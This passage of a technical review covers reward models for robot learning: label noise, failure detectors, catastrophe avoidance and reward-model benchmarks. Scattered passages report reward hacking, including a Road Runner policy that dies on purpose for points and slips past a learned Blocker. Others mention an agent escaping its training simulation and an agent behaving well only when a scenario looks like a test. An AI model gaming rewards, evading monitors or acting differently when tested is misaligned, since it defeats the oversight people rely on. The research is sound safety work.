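3. Put the same steps in the policy's training memory and let the policy practise briefly, so that it produces new behaviour.
4. Ask people to judge the new behaviour, and continue training the reward model on their answers.

People then don't have to spend their time confirming that random flailing is bad. The labels are safe when

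$$r(s_t,a_t) - r_{\min} < \epsilon$$

at every step, for some small $\epsilon$. Nobody can check this without the true reward, so Muslimani and Taylor choose data that probably satisfy it.

Adding the method to four existing algorithms on nine simulated tasks significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly harmed either. In a study where 16 people each judged 40 or 48 pairs per trial, the method also beat the one algorithm it was compared with. Data from a related task worked about as well, even when they came from partly trained policies that reached 15% to 20% of the full score.

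These labels suit random movement much better than failed attempts at the task. If an arm waving at random never gets beyond 5% progress, labelling it 0 causes a squared error of at most 0.0025. In the early pour, the cup is halfway through the task at frame 4, so a label of 0 there causes an error of 0.25, a hundred times as much. Random movement also contains few hard negatives. Pre-training on it is a good start because it teaches a model to recognise movement that achieves nothing, but it won't help the model detect a small failure such as two spilled nuts.

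### Labels written by other models

Teams increasingly use a large model to label the recordings that a smaller one learns from. The smaller model then learns the larger one's errors too, and Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that when it agrees with a related model, the cause may be a shared bias. For this reason, a person checked the test grades for RoboReward.

Reward models also label data for policies. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), which describes a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, used Robometer's scores to choose training examples. In a task with a marker pen, Robometer sometimes failed to distinguish precise from imprecise placement. The team kept only examples whose estimated advantage exceeded 0.1. A threshold like this removes doubtful cases, but not a bad placement that the reward model confidently scores as good.

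One way to find wrong labels is to ask the same model two kinds of question and check whether the answers contradict each other. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 mini grade robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The grades contradicted the comparison in 20.15% of pairs. The comparisons agreed better with human judgments, so the researchers kept them and changed the grades as little as possible to match.

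Take four videos with the grades A = 2, B = 1, C = 5 and D = 3, and suppose the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, B, D, A, C. In that order the grades are 1, 3, 2, 5. D has a higher grade than A although A won the comparison. The method replaces both grades with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, so the final grades are 1, 3, 3, 5. In general it finds the numbers $\hat s_i$ that minimise

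$$\sum_i (\hat s_i - s_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat s_1 \le \hat s_2 \le \dots \le \hat s_m,$$

where $s_i$ are the original grades in order from worst to best.

The repair guarantees that the training data has no contradictions, partly because ties don't count as contradictions. A and D now have the same grade even though A won their comparison. Wang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are right, the repaired grades, before rounding, are at least as close to the truth as the originals. If the comparisons share a bias, the repair copies it into the grades.

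The gain in accuracy was small. With the repair, the smaller of two reward models scored 77.96 out of 100 overall, compared with 77.09 when trained on the original labels. Its grades and comparisons agreed 71.9% of the time, up from 64.8%. But the repaired version also had an extra round of reinforcement learning on the changed grades. Without that round it scored 76.59, below the unrepaired version. No model received the same extra training on the original grades, so the results don't show how much the repair itself contributed.

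Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is correct, because the models could all share an error. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) uses successive versions of a robot policy to relabel the actions in old recordings, and accepts a new label only if the versions agree. To allow for shared errors, it treats an accepted label as the centre of a range of plausible actions instead of an exact target. In *PEARL* (2023), the reward model similarly predicts a range of rewards for each trajectory, so that one wrong preference label has less influence.

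### When noise is worse than no negatives

Random errors move the scores closer together but usually leave them in the right order. If a fraction $f$ of labels is flipped, the best score for a clear success falls to $1-f$ and the best score for a clear failure rises to $f$. At $f=0.2$ these are 0.8 and 0.2, which is much better than the constant score a model can give when it has no negatives. The two scores become equal only at $f=0.5$.

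Random label errors affect rare failures first, because there are few examples to average over. If a mistake appears in five recordings and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, most of the five labels will be right 94% of the time. At a 40% chance, that falls to 68%.

Noise also makes training less efficient. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for a simple classifier that already predicts the correct probability $p$ of a positive label. The average squared size of its training signal is proportional to

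$$p(1-p)(1-4f) + f .$$

For a clear success with $p=0.99$, this is about 0.01 without noise and 0.106 with 10% of labels flipped. The noise makes the example disturb the model about eleven times as much, even though the model has nothing left to learn from it.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. Suppose only 2% of all labels are wrong, but they include every spill in which the nuts land behind the plate. The model learns that such a spill is a success. It can likewise learn that an unusual success, such as the left-handed pour, is a failure if every recording of it is labelled that way. In both cases, the model might have judged correctly from its pretraining if it had never seen those recordings.

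No robot experiment here directly shows how noisy negatives must be before they are worse than none. *PAVE* (2026) comes closest. It flipped some of the labels that a value model had given to a robot policy's attempts, and success on one simulated benchmark fell from 87.0% to 83.8% with 10% flipped and to 82.7% with 20%. It didn't report a version without those labels, and it warns that systematic errors on rare recoveries are a separate risk.

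The evidence from language models conflicts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, cites a case in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) got good results with random errors in 60% of the training answers, though with errors in 90% the results were worse than from training on one correct example. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that some models tolerated an error rate of 70% and others deteriorated at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance fell at error rates of 20% to 30%, and it found no safe level.

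Part of the explanation is probably that a policy can exploit some errors and not others. It can't reliably produce an answer that matches a random wrong number, but it can repeat a mistake that a judge always accepts. Wrongly rejecting good answers can also change behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. Labels inferred from the final outcome have both kinds of error, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes for steps in mathematical reasoning.

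### Checking a sample by hand

An overall error rate can hide the errors that matter most, so a team should sample each label separately. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 recordings labelled as successes and 1,000 labelled as failures. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten recordings labelled as failures, so the team watches 100 with each label. It finds 5 wrong labels among the successes and 20 among the failures.

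Scaled up to the full dataset, that is 450 hidden failures and 200 hidden successes, so 6.5% of all labels are wrong. But the dataset then contains about 1,250 real failures, and 36% of them are labelled as successes, even though only 5% of the success labels are wrong. The estimate of hidden failures is rough, since 5 errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with anything from about 150 to 1,000. Even if the sample had no errors, there could still be about 270.

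The team should also divide the sample by task, robot and policy, because consistent errors tend to be concentrated in one of these groups. In *PAVE*, two people independently labelled part of a preplanned sample, then resolved their disagreements. They recorded spills separately from the main cause of failure, so that messy successes could be distinguished from clean ones. Reviewers should see every camera view but not the existing label or a model's explanation of it, since either could influence them.

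The team can also check the recordings most likely to be mislabeled. It trains a reward model on part of the data, scores the rest, and watches the highest-scoring recordings labeled as failures and the lowest-scoring ones labeled as successes. This finds wrong labels faster than random sampling, but misses those the model has learned to reproduce. The team also can't use these results to estimate the error rate, because it chose the recordings for looking mislabeled.

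## When failures cannot be collected

A team may have no failures to train on because its robot is new or because the failure it worries about would injure someone. Most methods for this situation replace failure data with an assumption, usually that unfamiliar behaviour is bad. Others ask people to judge hypothetical failures, which matters most for disasters that would be unacceptable to stage.

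### Alarms calibrated on successes

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, an alarm for robot policies that learns only from successes. At each moment of an attempt, it scores how much that moment differs from the successful demonstrations, and it goes off if the score crosses a threshold.

The team tried several scores. logpZO, which did best most often, uses a network that learns to turn observations from the demonstrations into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to become longer noise vectors than familiar ones, so the score is the vector's squared length. Another score, random network distillation, trains a network on the demonstrations to copy the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy tends to be poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the score is the size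 of the error.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to set a limit with a known error rate. The team runs the policy, keeps the successful attempts and calculates their average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$. It then adds a margin $h_t$, wide enough that a new successful attempt with scores $D_t$ satisfies

$$P\big(D_t \le \mu_t + h_t \ \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

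With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of new successes should set off the alarm, provided that conditions have not changed.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. For example, an alarm that goes off in 5% of successes and 57% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 76%. Both averages use the best-performing score in each setting, which a team could not identify without failures to test on.

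The alarms often coincided with a visible mistake, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. But the scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. An alarm based on such scores could miss a spill if the arm moved normally throughout.

### What the false-alarm rate leaves out

One objection that Tian and colleagues discuss is that uncertainty estimates make failure data unnecessary. FAIL-Detect supports the objection, since it caught many failures without training on any. The reply is that nobody can calibrate the false-positive rate without some failures. (Xu and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite error, a false alarm during a success.)

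The reply is correct, because the conformal guarantee depends only on the scores of successes. Suppose someone replaces the score with a random number drawn once per attempt and sets the threshold so that 5% of successes exceed it. The guarantee still holds, but the alarm misses 95% of failures, and no test on successes can distinguish it from a good alarm.

Choosing $\alpha$ is also partly guesswork without failures. Raising it from 5% to 10% adds at most five false alarms per 100 successes, and a team can measure that increase. The change may catch one more failure per 100, or thirty more, but the team needs scores from real failures to find out.

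Still, a team needs far fewer failures to check an alarm than to train one. If an alarm catches all 30 failures in a test, its miss rate for failures of that kind is probably below 10%. A team could therefore train on successes alone and save a few failures for testing. But the miss rate stays unknown for a disaster that nobody is allowed to stage even once.

### The cost of treating the unfamiliar as bad

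An unusual success can also be flagged as a failure. Xu and colleagues tested this on the real robot by starting with a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or by replacing the white and grey cleaning towels with a green one. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most of the scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every success. In simulation, moving a camera by 10 centimetres did not cause this problem.

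Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but the robot has to succeed there first. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may justify a lower score for a clumsy fold, but it doesn't justify lowering the score because the towel is a different colour.

A false alarm that stops the robot takes someone a few minutes to check. It does more harm when the same score is used to lower the reward in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns to avoid anything new, including a better way to pour.

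*SAFE* (2025) argues that the assumption is too restrictive for general-purpose policies, because people want to use them on new tasks. Its detector therefore learns from both successes and failures. It takes the numbers in the policy's last internal layer as input, and a small network turns them into a value between 0 and 1 at each step. The running total of these values is the failure score $s_t$. Training minimises

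$$\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. This raises the scores of failed attempts and lowers those of successful ones, and nobody has to mark when a failure began. A second version replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. Both versions set their thresholds by conformal prediction on successes, as FAIL-Detect does.

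The table shows the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50. The figures are averages over simulated benchmarks.

| Detector | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 81.3 | 73.9 |
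| logpZO, fitted to both | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Random network distillation, fitted to both | 74.6 | 66.0 |

SAFE had the largest advantage on new tasks, where a detector that only recognises familiar scenes should have the most trouble. But the table doesn't show how much the failures helped, because every detector in it used them. LogpZO and random network distillation each used one model fitted to successes and another fitted to failures, and took the difference between their scores. SAFE's 78 also can't be compared with FAIL-Detect's 76%, because the measures, policies and tasks all differ. Training SAFE's network with and without failures would be a better test, but without failures the network can minimise its loss by giving everything a score of zero.

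### Lower values away from the demonstrations

A value model can also treat unfamiliar situations as bad. Luo and colleagues do this in a method called VINS. For a state $s$ that no demonstration visits, let $\Pi(s)$ be the nearest state that one does visit. The value should be

$$V(s) = V\big(\Pi(s)\big) - \lambda\,\lVert s-\Pi(s)\rVert ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly value falls with distance. If the nearest demonstrated state is worth −10 and $\lambda$ is 50 per metre, a state 10 centimetres away is worth −15. A policy that seeks higher values then tends to return to the demonstrated path.

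To train the model, VINS adds random noise to demonstrated states and gives the resulting states these lower values. It also learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. To choose an action, VINS generates small variations on the action that an imitation policy would take and picks the one whose predicted next state has the highest value.

With 100 demonstrations of a simulated pick-and-place task, imitation alone succeeded 66.8% of the time and VINS 75.7%. On a pushing task, the rates were 37.3% and 44.0%. When Luo and colleagues left out the noisy states, VINS did worse than imitation alone, succeeding 48.5% of the time on pick-and-place and 29.3% on pushing. In these tests, the value model helped only when something constrained its estimates for states outside the demonstrations, but a rough assumption was enough.

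The assumption is least accurate where mistakes are most serious. VINS requires that a robot slightly off the path can get back to it, and Luo and colleagues explicitly exclude cases such as a robot falling off a cliff. Distance is also a poor measure of harm. A cup 3 centimetres off its usual path may still be over the plate or may be over the table, but the penalty is the same. Adding noise works for positions and joint angles but may not make sense for camera images, where it produces a grainy picture of the cup in the same place.

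Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method for learning from stored data, lowers the value of unfamiliar actions instead. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $a_D$ be the action in the recording. The method adds a multiple of

$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_D)$$

to the training loss. Suppose there are two actions, and the network gives the recorded one a value of 1 and the other a value of 2. The extra term then pushes the unrecorded action down with a force of 0.73 and the recorded one up with the same force.

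Luo and colleagues argue against penalising actions just because they are unseen. The action that corrects a mistake may be one that no expert ever needed, so the penalty would discourage recovery. This objection is strongest for clean demonstrations, because recordings that include missed grasps followed by successful retries already contain some of the corrections.

### Disagreement, and asking for help

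Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but disagreement can be unreliable when inputs differ only subtly from the training data.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes such a case in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the policy collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy skilfully jumped past it and ran to the wall.

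They then let the policy hand control to an expert when it seemed uncertain. Asking for help when an ensemble was uncertain did no better than choosing levels at random, and neither did asking when a standard method detected an unfamiliar input. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. Asking whenever the policy gave its preferred action a low probability worked better. Asking with a fixed chance at every step also worked well, because longer attempts were more likely to get help. But running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and this kind of help would come too late in a task where the first wrong move breaks something.

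These were tests of policies, but a reward model can abstain in a similar way, by passing a doubtful attempt to a person instead of scoring it. Plaut argues that some questions have no answer in the training data. If a robot learned to make coffee on empty counters and now finds a vase in the way, its data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The networks in an ensemble may not even disagree about it, since the vase may not affect any of their outputs.

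If the model refers the question to a person, the answer resolves it and gives the team a new labelled example. That example is negative if the person answers that breaking the vase is bad. Abstention is therefore partly a way to collect judgments about failure, but it works only if the model detects when to refer a question.

### Better instructions and explicit rules

A team that uses a pretrained vision-language model as its judge can improve the instruction instead of the model. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, do this with a method called Demo2Reward, which usually needs only three demonstrations in simulation. It cuts each one off at every possible point, so that clips ending before the task is complete count as negatives. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new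 instruction if it raises

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted},$$

and repeats this 100 times.

In a task where a robot puts a can in its place, the judge at first accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007, only 0.007 more than the score of a useless instruction that made the judge always answer "no". Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten separate searches for each task because a search that found an always-"no" instruction seldom recovered.

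The method also achieved its perfect rejection rate on the same clips it used to choose the instruction. One instruction it found described a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge perceived the stick as red when the gripper was close to it. Such wording may stop working if the lighting or the camera changes.

Even so, the new instructions helped policies learn. When a real robot practised putting a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the original, and about as high as with a hand-written success check. Accepting attempts too early was evidently a serious fault in the original judge, and unfinished demonstrations are good examples of the attempts it wrongly accepted. They contain no dropped lids, so any improvement in recognising that failure has to come from the model's pretraining.

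Explicit rules can cover a failure without an example of it. For instance, a team can multiply the learned score by a check,

$$R(\tau) = R_\theta(\tau)\times \mathbf{1}[\text{no rule broken}],$$

where the last term is 1 if the attempt $\tau$ broke no rule and 0 otherwise. If one rule limits the force on the gripper, an attempt that crushes the cup scores 0 however successful it looks on video.

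Such a rule works only if its measurements are accurate. Gumbsch and colleagues mention success checks that track coloured pixels in part of a camera image, and describe them as fragile. A rule that counts nuts outside the plate fails if the arm hides them from the camera. Rules also cover only the dangers that someone thought of. They are most useful for a few severe outcomes that a sensor can measure directly, and less useful for judging whether a pour was tidy.

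### Disasters that must not happen even once

A team can accept some ordinary mistakes and correct them. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) considers events so bad that they must never happen, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He asks how a system could learn to avoid such an event without causing it.

His model assumes a judge, which he calls an oracle, that can decide whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic. The record can be invented, so training can begin before the system takes any real action. The judge should call a record catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Once the system is acting in the world, there is no time to consult the judge.

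With unlimited access to the judge, the training procedure is simple:

1. Run the system in every possible environment and judge each record.
2. If one is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain and start again.
3. When none is left, let the system act in the real world.

Christiano notes that this process eventually ends if the system is a competent learner, but the search can be very large. If the environment can produce ten different observations at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences to try.

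Christiano therefore proposes replacing the search with an adversary, a second system that learns to invent environments in which the first one fails catastrophically. If the adversary is unsuccessful a set number of times in a row, the first system will hopefully not cause a catastrophe in the real world either. He writes that this approach has serious problems and probably can't work on its own. He also doubts that people can judge very capable systems unaided, because a catastrophic action might look harmless to them.

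A commenter on the post questions another assumption, that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the judge considers only outcomes, no policy is safe in an environment that can produce a terrible outcome regardless of the system's actions. Either what the environment can do must be limited, or the judge must take into account whether the system could have known that its action would cause harm. Designers of a reward model for driving face the same choice when a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop.

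Some chance of catastrophe may remain after the adversary stops finding examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats this chance as a quantity to estimate:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))\big),$$

the probability that the model $M$, given an input $x$ from the distribution $D$, produces an output that a catastrophe detector $C$ flags. Random testing is an expensive way to measure a small probability, since a team would need about three million inputs to be fairly sure of finding a one-in-a-million catastrophe. The estimate also depends on how good the detector is.

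### Blocking the action before it happens

A person who stops a dangerous action creates a negative example without letting the disaster happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games, treating certain outcomes as catastrophic. One of them watched the policy for about four and a half hours, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the policy. A network called the Blocker then learned from these decisions and took over from the human. The researchers preferred a learned Blocker to hand-written rules because rules do not scale to complex settings with many kinds of accident.

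The catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders were simple, and none occurred. The Pong Blocker even worked on a policy that had already learned to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. The policy could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the policy learned to wait in the top right-hand corner of the screen to be caught, and the Blocker failed to classify this as dangerous. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. A few wrong labels had evidently been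 enough to let the policy get past the Blocker.

A policy that received large penalties for catastrophes, but that nobody blocked from causing them, still caused them occasionally. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. After the policy stopped making the mistake, further training gradually erased what it had learned. This is another reason to keep old failures in the training data of a reward model that continues to learn.

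The main obstacle is human time, which they estimate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about four and a half hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid the danger, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take about 110 days, because a safer policy attempts catastrophes less often.

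Blocking also requires that a person can recognise and avert the danger at the last moment. That is often possible when an arm approaches a glass, but not when a car is already going too fast to stop.

Robotics teams now use similar interventions in reinforcement learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that assigns a negative reward at the moment a person takes over. The person's correction doesn't have to be close to optimal, because the intervention itself is informative. But the label records a person's prediction, which is sometimes wrong, as Gokmen and colleagues noted.

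### Judging imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose showing people behaviour that never happened. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to invent trajectories, asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains reward models on the labels. It looks for four kinds of trajectory:

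| Imagined trajectory | Reason for asking about it |
|---|---|
| Several reward models disagree about it | The answer is likely to change their scores |
| The predicted reward is very high | It may be a false positive |
| The predicted reward is very low | It adds unsafe examples to the data |
| It is unlike earlier examples | It widens coverage |

To find each one, ReQueST maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

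where $J$ measures one of the four properties and $p(\tau)$ is how likely the learned model considers the trajectory. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectory realistic, and a small one allows stranger scenes. Asking about trajectories with high predicted rewards does the same job as having a person check a policy's best-scoring attempts, except that no robot has to carry them out.

One experiment used a map with a goal and a trap in opposite corners. The policy started far from the trap in training and next to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the policy never entered the trap. Reward models that learned only from behaviour in the training environment classified none of the unsafe states correctly, and their policies failed 75% of the time.

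The labels came from a program that knew the right answers, so the experiment didn't test whether people can judge strange scenes. That matters because the best $\lambda$ differed between tasks. The map task needed $\lambda = 0$, which allows physically impossible trajectories, and Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that this setting would do best. In a car-racing game with images, the method worked best when every trajectory was possible under the learned model. The game's unsafe states were patches of ground beside the road, so the experiment didn't test crashes either.

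Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the same idea with real people. The task was to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring as safely as they could, and a network trained on their recordings learned to generate video of what would happen next. Contractors then spent only 10 hours rating 700 generated clips, drawing a curve for each to show how good each moment was, with negative values near danger.

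In the version with the edge, the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining unsafe events came mainly from the contractors' own slips. The resulting policy collected two of the three apples on average.

The learned reward measured closeness to an apple, so on its own it would have made the policy stand next to one instead of eating it. Rahtz and colleagues added a rule that gave a bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant that the apple had been eaten. Turning sharply away from an apple might also trigger the bonus, which would be a false positive.

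In the most informative test, the team removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, then retrained the video model, collected new curves and retrained the reward model. The policy's safety did not change significantly, even though no part of the system had learned from an unsafe event.

This probably worked because the contractors, following their instructions, gave low scores to positions near the edge, so the reward model could learn to penalize approaching it without ever seeing a fall. The same approach should work for a robot carrying a glass towards the edge of a table. It would not work if the dangerous part of the floor looked just like the rest.

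### Simulated crashes

For driving, developers can build the simulator by hand instead of learning it from recordings. The simulator can place a child behind a parked van, vary the car's speed, and label each run with whether the car hits the child and how hard. It can then replay a crash with the brakes applied half a second earlier, which gives a reward model a failure and a matching success without anyone getting hurt.

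A simulator's labels are only as accurate as its physics. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 22 metres. A simulator that models the wet road as dry would label a pedestrian 18 metres away as safe when the real car would hit them. Running the same simulation more times would not correct the error.

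Human behavior is harder to simulate than a car's brakes. Saunders and colleagues point out that humans can't feasibly be simulated accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. For example, another driver may slow down, wave a self-driving car through or panic, partly in response to what the car does.

A simulator also reflects what its designers expect. Plaut cites an official investigation which found that a self-driving car collided with a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. If simulated pedestrians always use crosswalks, adding more simulated crashes won't fix that fault.

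### From imagined failures to real disasters

Training a reward model on imagined or small failures helps it score a real disaster only if what makes those examples bad is also present and visible in the disaster. A model trained on cups dropped from 10 and 30 centimetres will probably score a 20-centimetre drop correctly. Those examples help less when a cup falls on someone's foot, because the harm is to a person instead of the cup.

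A team can partly test whether a reward model generalizes from mild failures to severe ones. It can train the model on mild failures, hold out the most severe ones it can produce safely, and check whether the model ranks these below the mild ones. If the model doesn't, there is little reason to trust it on anything worse. If it does, that is evidence about failures that get worse in the same way, such as larger spills, but not about new kinds of harm.

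The simulation must also keep failures from affecting the real world. *Online Learning 2*, a post about learning with catastrophes, notes that failures during exploration are no longer acceptable if an AI system can escape its training simulation. This isn't a concern for a simulated arm, but a software agent with a network connection might affect real computers. The post also says that the distribution of real inputs may be hard to know, so a simulator can depict every scene accurately and still show a different mix of scenes from the one the system will encounter in use.

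The case for broader training sets is that they turn some unfamiliar situations into familiar ones, or at least into cases that lie between familiar ones. Varying the lighting, the rooms and the wording of instructions also makes it harder for a model to rely on irrelevant details. A small share of unusual, high-stakes examples adds little to the cost of training and gives the model direct evidence where it would otherwise have to extrapolate. Plaut agrees that more diverse training probably helps, but argues that it can't cover everything, because the world keeps changing after training ends.

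Nobody knows in advance which variations matter, either, and ten features of a street scene with five settings each allow almost ten million combinations. The new examples also need correct labels. If a program can generate new dangerous situations and judge each one correctly, the team could use that program as the judge instead of the learned model. Without such a program, the new examples may only repeat obvious cases that the model already scores correctly.

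Staged disasters may also be recognizable as staged. A reward model may learn to give low scores only to crashes with the simulator's graphics, and a capable language-model agent may learn to behave well only when a scenario resembles a test. More varied and realistic scenes make these shortcuts less useful, but the team still can't check the result on a real disaster.

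## Testing a reward model before a policy is trained on it

Training a policy on a learned reward takes thousands of attempts, so it is worth checking the reward model for faults first. Many of the usual tests miss the faults that matter, because a reward model can pass these tests without recognising failures.

### What the usual metrics measure

Value-order correlation is the clearest case, because a clock gets a perfect score on it. In RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues, the clock beat every reward model on this measure but detected none of the moments when a robot lost progress. In tests by Leng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.989 on the same measure but identified none of the failed steps.

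The same correlation is more useful for comparing instructions. Ma and colleagues paired videos of 13 tasks with right and wrong descriptions, and for nine of the tasks GVL's correlation was highest with the right one. A score that tracked only elapsed time would have had a correlation of 1 with every description, so it could not have told them apart. *RoboValue* is stricter and passes a model on an episode only if the model's score rises more under the true instruction than under every altered one.

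Accuracy is misleading too, because 90.2% of the progress changes in RRM-Bench-1K are rises. A model that always answered "rising" would therefore beat the best real model, which was right 86.5% of the time.

The F1 score for falls avoids this problem. Let precision $P$ be the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall $R$ the share of real falls that the model predicts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

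A model that never predicts a fall scores 0. The best score in the benchmark's main test with one camera was 0.366, from a model with a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.244.

### How 27 reward models scored real setbacks

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, and the failures in them were not staged. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned the marks into a progress score that can fall. Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, separate real progress from the signs that usually accompany it.

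| Suite | Example | What a good reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| Action without effect | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper | Scores it below a wipe that removes the stain |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Scores it below the right basket |
| Lost achievement | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lowers the score |
| Hidden evidence | The camera faces the front of a drawer and doesn't show what went in | Reports that it can't tell |

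The 27 systems included 19 specialised reward models and seven general-purpose vision-language models. The best systems judged whole attempts well. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts that Robometer scored highest, all of them were fully complete, compared with an expected 47% for a random 10%.

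No model detected falls well. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score, 0.366, when given the whole video, but it missed three quarters of the falls. When given only two neighbouring frames at a time, it found 36% of the falls, and about two thirds of its predicted falls were false. Some of the difficulty comes from the limited camera view. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, the two-frame version's F1 score rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when the model received all three.

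How well the models detected a fall also depended heavily on its cause. A model that predicts falls at random will catch some of every kind, so Liang, Lin and colleagues compared the share of each kind a model caught with its base rate, which is how often it predicted a fall anywhere. Every general-purpose model beat its base rate by at least 10 percentage points on the 704 falls that followed a drop or a bad release, but none beat it by more than 4 points on the 54 that followed a placement in the wrong location. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success until someone checks the instruction.

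Robometer detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved, 40 points above its base rate. Those 66 falls came from only seven attempts, so that figure could easily change with more data.

A separate test used 34 failed attempts from the suites on missing effects and broken constraints. It measured what share of them received a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for the reward model that Leng and colleagues trained, 9% for Robometer and 72% for the larger version of VLAC.

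None of the systems could report that the camera had missed the important event. In the two-frame test, six of the seven general-purpose models predicted progress on 55% to 99% of the changes in views that showed nothing of the task. This was partly because the prompt allowed only two answers, "closer" and "further". A team that wants its reward model to abstain has to include that option.

### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

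A policy can still learn a specific mistake from a reward model that separates most failures from successes. *CriticHack* demonstrates this with a simulated robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer opens less than 54 millimetres and the upper one opens more than 20 millimetres further.

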